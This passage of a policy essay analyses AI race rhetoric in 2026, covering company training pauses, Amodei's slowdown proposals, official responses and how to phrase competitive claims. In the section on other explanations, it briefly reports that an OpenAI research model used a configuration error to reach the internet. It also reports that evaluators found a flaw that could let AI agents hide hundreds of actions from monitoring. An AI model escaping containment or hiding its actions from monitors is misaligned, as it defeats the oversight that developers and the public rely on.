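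The other charges are weaker. Musk supported Amodei although he runs a competitor, which is odd if the plan was to lock in Anthropic's lead over other American companies. The plan could still have favoured the established companies as a group over start-ups and Chinese developers. Trump's claim that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" conflicts with Sacks's charge that they were seeking an advantage from it.

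Amodei's November proposals also lack two protections that a self-interested company would want. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI more strictly, and he wrote that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A developer motivated mainly by fear of liability, the motive Sacks suggested, would have asked for that shield.

Slowing down could be a good idea even if the critics are right about motive. A company that wants to protect its lead has a reason to propose limits that bind everyone, and such limits could reduce the danger whoever profits from them. A government needs to know whether the rules would apply to the leaders' most advanced work. For example, making companies wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor would hold back a company at the frontier more than a start-up that has no frontier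 model.

### How the three predictions fared

The accurate-report view predicted the companies' conduct fairly well. They asked for verification and for rules that would apply to everyone, and they kept most of their speed in the meantime. The strict form of the prediction failed, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work without any agreement. A milder version still fits the evidence, in which a company can slow down alone for a few weeks but won't do so for several months unless its rivals do too. The other half of the prediction, that the companies would slow down substantially under a verified agreement, is untested because there has been no such agreement.

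The prediction from justification fits the Trump administration best. When American companies offered to slow down, the president said that the danger did not exist, rather than asking whether China would join them. His advisers had dismissed such fears before, so the argument was not entirely new, but it means that the claim about China was not the only reason for the decision. The evidence about the companies is weaker. Pachocki's argument about defence, Amodei's about the benefits of AI and OpenAI's about competition would all still apply if a rival promised to stop. But Amodei has written about the benefits for years, and he and Pachocki used their essays to argue for going slower. The companies' behaviour would look more like justification if they began to rely on these arguments after a workable agreement was on offer.

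The evidence that race rhetoric is a self-fulfilling belief is mixed. The best support comes from outside inspection, where one company's move seems to have led others to follow. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on September 12 without waiting for anyone. The accord called for outside auditors at six companies 17 days later, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Signals about speed had much less effect. OpenAI's pause in August did not lead Anthropic to pause, and Amodei attributed his own six-week delay to the need for better security and alignment rather than to anything OpenAI had done. The prediction remains untested between the United States and China, since neither government has given anything up to signal restraint.

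#### Other explanations for the same conduct

Security failures explain much of the slowdown without reference to rivals. OpenAI's July pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Its September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, which showed that the improvements made since July had not been enough, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Pausing to fix a security problem does not commit a company to developing less AI. Semafor similarly argued that OpenAI could not last as a company with unreliable products and so had to stop and fix them. OpenAI denied that the August measures were simply a reaction to Hugging Face and said they were part of a broader tightening of standards, in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic likewise said that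 no particular incident had caused its delay. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of deliberate restraint than any of OpenAI's pauses, although it is also the most recent and the least complete.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was so high. A company short of chips gives up less by postponing a training run, since it can use them to serve paying customers instead. Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused.

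A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible, which could explain a cautious essay, but investors also reward growth. Martin observed that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's call, and he expected the market to discourage both companies from acting on their own warnings. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may be less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still had a way to pay for its plans.

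Weak verification makes all of this conduct hard for rivals and the public to interpret. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and said so on October 23. For those three weeks, a competitor relying on public announcements could not have known whether OpenAI was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like that can be enough to make each firm prefer to stop second. Outside evaluators should shorten the delay, but their early findings show that they have a lot to check. METR and Redwood Research, two such evaluators, reported in October that a flaw in OpenAI's systems could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

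Less than three months passed between Amodei's first essay and the Chinese advisers' reply, which is too short a time to tell whether a company has changed course or only postponed a few weeks of work. Anthropic's delayed training run should begin in January 2027. If Anthropic extends the delay while its competitors keep going, it will have shown more willingness to slow down alone than it or OpenAI showed in 2026.

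## How to describe competition without encouraging it

Someone who believes that a rival is racing still has to decide how to say so. An early warning about this came from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they wrote in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan. They separated three sets of risks:

- Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It turns a question that many groups should discuss into a contest of us against them, and it can frighten people into starting a race.
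- An actual race can do harm whoever wins it, because competitors cut corners on safety and governance and may come into conflict.
- Winning can do harm too, because it could concentrate power in whichever group came first.

Even a speaker who is sure that a race is under way has to consider the risks of talking about it, since talk can draw in new competitors or hurry existing ones. Hagendorff (2019) warned in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of 21 sets of ethical guidelines, that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely.

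Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared priority for the good of the world, or as a tool that countries could develop together to address safety-critical problems they all face. Others have since made similar proposals. Max Scott, a former American diplomat, wants AI policy to include poorer countries and their data. He points out that a system trained by and for Californians may work badly in Cameroon (Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*).

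These descriptions suit a summit speech but are less useful to an official who has just learned that a rival army is buying AI models, because they don't address the rivalry. Denying the race altogether has a different weakness. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth running, but the second claim could be true even if the first were false. A replacement for race talk needs to describe a real competitor accurately without encouraging that competitor to hurry.

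### A blunt claim rewritten

Bessent's remark of September 2026 is a good one to practise on: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". An official who shared his worry could have said this instead:

> DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies are building models close to the best American ones, and some of these companies say they want AGI. We don't know whether the Chinese government does. We are afraid that if American companies stopped for a year, Chinese models would become better than ours at breaking into computer systems, and the Chinese military would use them before we could fix the weaknesses in our own systems. So we won't stop for a year on our own. We would be more worried if Beijing gave most of its best chips to one or two developers, and less worried if China's largest training runs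 stopped growing. If China limits those runs, we will limit ours in the same way, for as long as each side can inspect the other's largest data centres.

The rewritten claim names a specific rival, because "the Chinese" could mean a government, an army or several companies that compete with one another, and the evidence about each is different.

The rewrite also specifies what the winner would gain. "Nothing else matters" and Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" leave listeners to imagine the worst. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks of any supposed lead, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The rewrite gives one capability, breaking into computer systems, and a period of a year. Scott notes that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, whereas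 AI development has no definite end. A speaker can still say what the rival would be able to do.

The first two sentences state what the speaker knows and doesn't know, and the third states a fear. A listener can accept the facts about DeepSeek while doubting that a year's pause would let China overtake. Bessent's version combines the facts, the fear and the decision, so a listener has to accept or reject them together.

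A developer can say "we won't stop for a year alone" instead of "we can't pause", which describes pausing as impossible. The new wording presents continuing as a choice and leaves room for a shorter pause, a slower pace or a joint slowdown.

In the fifth sentence, the speaker says what evidence would change their mind, and in which direction. Reporters can check for that evidence a year later. Beijing also learns which of its actions worry Washington, which helps a government that wants to avoid a race more than a general accusation would.

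The offer at the end does the most to stop the claim from encouraging a race, because it puts a joint slowdown back among the possible outcomes. The offer must include a way to check compliance, since rivals have good reason to doubt a bare promise. Large data centres are sensible to inspect because their chips and power supply are hard to hide.

Some officials can't honestly say the last sentence. If they would keep going regardless of what China did, because they want American dominance or think the danger is a hoax, they should say that. Voters would then know that China's refusal to stop isn't the officials' reason for continuing.

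The rewrite is much longer than the original, too long for a minister answering a shouted question. The minister could instead say "We'll slow down if China does and lets us check," which has ten words, the same number as Bessent's remark.

### How a public statement creates common knowledge

John Schulman signed the July 2026 petition to help create common knowledge rather than just private agreement, so that each side also knows what the others know.

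Two companies can keep racing even though both want to slow down and each knows that the other does. Suppose, as in the assurance game, that the head of each company would slow down only if they thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A mutual friend tells each of them privately that the other would like to slow down. Neither knows whether the friend has spoken to the other too, and a rival who hasn't heard the message will assume the worst and race. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the friend passed the message on, each puts the chance of the other slowing down at 60% or less. That is below two-thirds, so both keep racing.

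A public statement removes that doubt. When both sign it, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see theirs. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and they have a good deal of influence over how fast their companies train models.

The petition also shows that people can say there is a race without provoking anyone. Its signatories describe competitive pressure that affects their own side too, then ask for tools to relieve it. They don't accuse any rival of being unwilling to stop.

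However, the signatories established fairly little as common knowledge. None of them promised to slow down, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. A company could read the whole list and still not know whether any rival would delay its next training run. The best-known signatories also worked for American companies, so the list could do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other.

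Public race claims also create common knowledge. If an official privately tells a colleague that the country can't pause, the damage may end there. When a cabinet member says it on the record, every developer hears it and knows that the others have heard it. A developer who thinks the claim is wrong may still speed up, because its competitors might believe it.

### What careful language can cost

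The most serious objection is that mild language can leave a country unprepared for a real threat. Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals, as American analysts did before the first Soviet atomic bomb. A government that spoke only of shared priorities might struggle to fund cyber defence or export controls, and its own officials might start to discount the threat.

This objection is stronger against changing the subject than against the rewritten claim, which mentions both the Chinese military and a specific danger. Vague language has another drawback. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is dangerous because its ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagrees and sees the race itself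 as the greater risk. If Kreps is right, a soothing statement that hides what a country is building could be as harmful as a boast. Precise language should appeal to both, since it reduces ambiguity without adding to the race.

A rival can also exploit a conditional offer by accepting it and then cheating. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says Trump was right to reject a slowdown and declare that whoever wins AI wins. How much a rival would gain by cheating depends on the size of the lead and how quickly the cheating is detected. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, and companies in both countries agree to halve their pace. If the Chinese companies secretly continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. If inspectors discovered this after four months, the United States would have lost two months of its lead. If they took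 16 months, it would have lost the whole lead.

A country that is well ahead and can detect cheating quickly can therefore make this kind of offer without much risk. The offer is riskier if the country is level with its rival or can't see what the rival is doing. Whoever makes the offer can limit the danger by proposing a small slowdown first and a larger one after a successful inspection.

The rival may also regard cooperative language as strategy, as Beijing did when it dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script. Amodei made that easy by telling American readers that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This promise of a lasting lead may have reassured Congress, but it gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse. Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's remote access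 to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Speakers can't address the two audiences separately, because each will read what the other is told. They can at least separate an offer from demands they would make whatever the rival's answer, and say what the rival would gain by accepting. If they intend to keep the lead either way, leaving that out would make the offer look more deceptive when the rival found out.

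### Who should make the offer

A company controls its own training runs, so it can say what it would do if its competitors slowed down, but not what the United States would do if China slowed down. Amodei could suggest terms to Beijing, but only the US government could carry them out, and the president had rejected the idea within days.

Companies that call for restraint also want a say in its terms. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits that would preserve that lead. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he writes, but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He also questions Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines. Evaluators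 who depend on a company's permission are in a weaker position, and Karpf expects that many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at about $400,000 a year.

That is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but they should still be heard, because their staff know better than anyone how competition affects safety tests. It would be sensible for companies to state publicly what they would slow down and on what conditions, and for a government to decide what terms to offer another country. People who work for neither should report on what the rival is doing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw a role for the research community in this as early as 2018, and researchers often know colleagues on the other side. But researchers also have funders and careers to protect, so they should say how they know what they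 report.

### Mistakes in repeating race claims

Journalists sometimes report a speaker's claim as fact. In July 2026 Axios reported a "chilling consensus" among AI developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Less than three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training without waiting for anyone. The developers may still have been right that no lab could sustain a long slowdown alone, but a reporter could have asked each of them how many weeks their company could slow down on its own.

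Reporters and commentators also confuse pacing with a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, avoided this by writing that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Some of the petition's opponents did confuse the two. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a signatory who had earlier helped write the White House's Action Plan. Ball said that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

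Officials often write for a domestic audience and forget that rivals will also read their words. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recall, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A Chinese planner could quote that recommendation as proof of what the US government intends, even though the commission can only advise. American officials make the same mistake when they treat a Chinese adviser's speech as a government decision.

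Employees of AI companies repeat race claims to one another and to themselves. A company could tell its staff to avoid the word "race", but that would probably change little. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional software developers considered 11 ethical problems at work. The answers of those who had seen their profession's code of ethics did not differ to a statistically significant degree from the answers of those who hadn't. Employees might achieve more by asking colleagues which rival they mean and how they know that rival wouldn't slow down.

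Such a colleague could have helped Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. On September 13, 2026, he wrote in a blog post that if he slacked off, other companies would still build the AI that was about to overtake him in his own speciality. Since everyone else was so fixated on destroying themselves, he concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He may well be right that slacking off wouldn't save his career. But he was wrong about "everyone", because less than seven weeks earlier 1,171 people at frontier AI companies had asked for a way to slow down.
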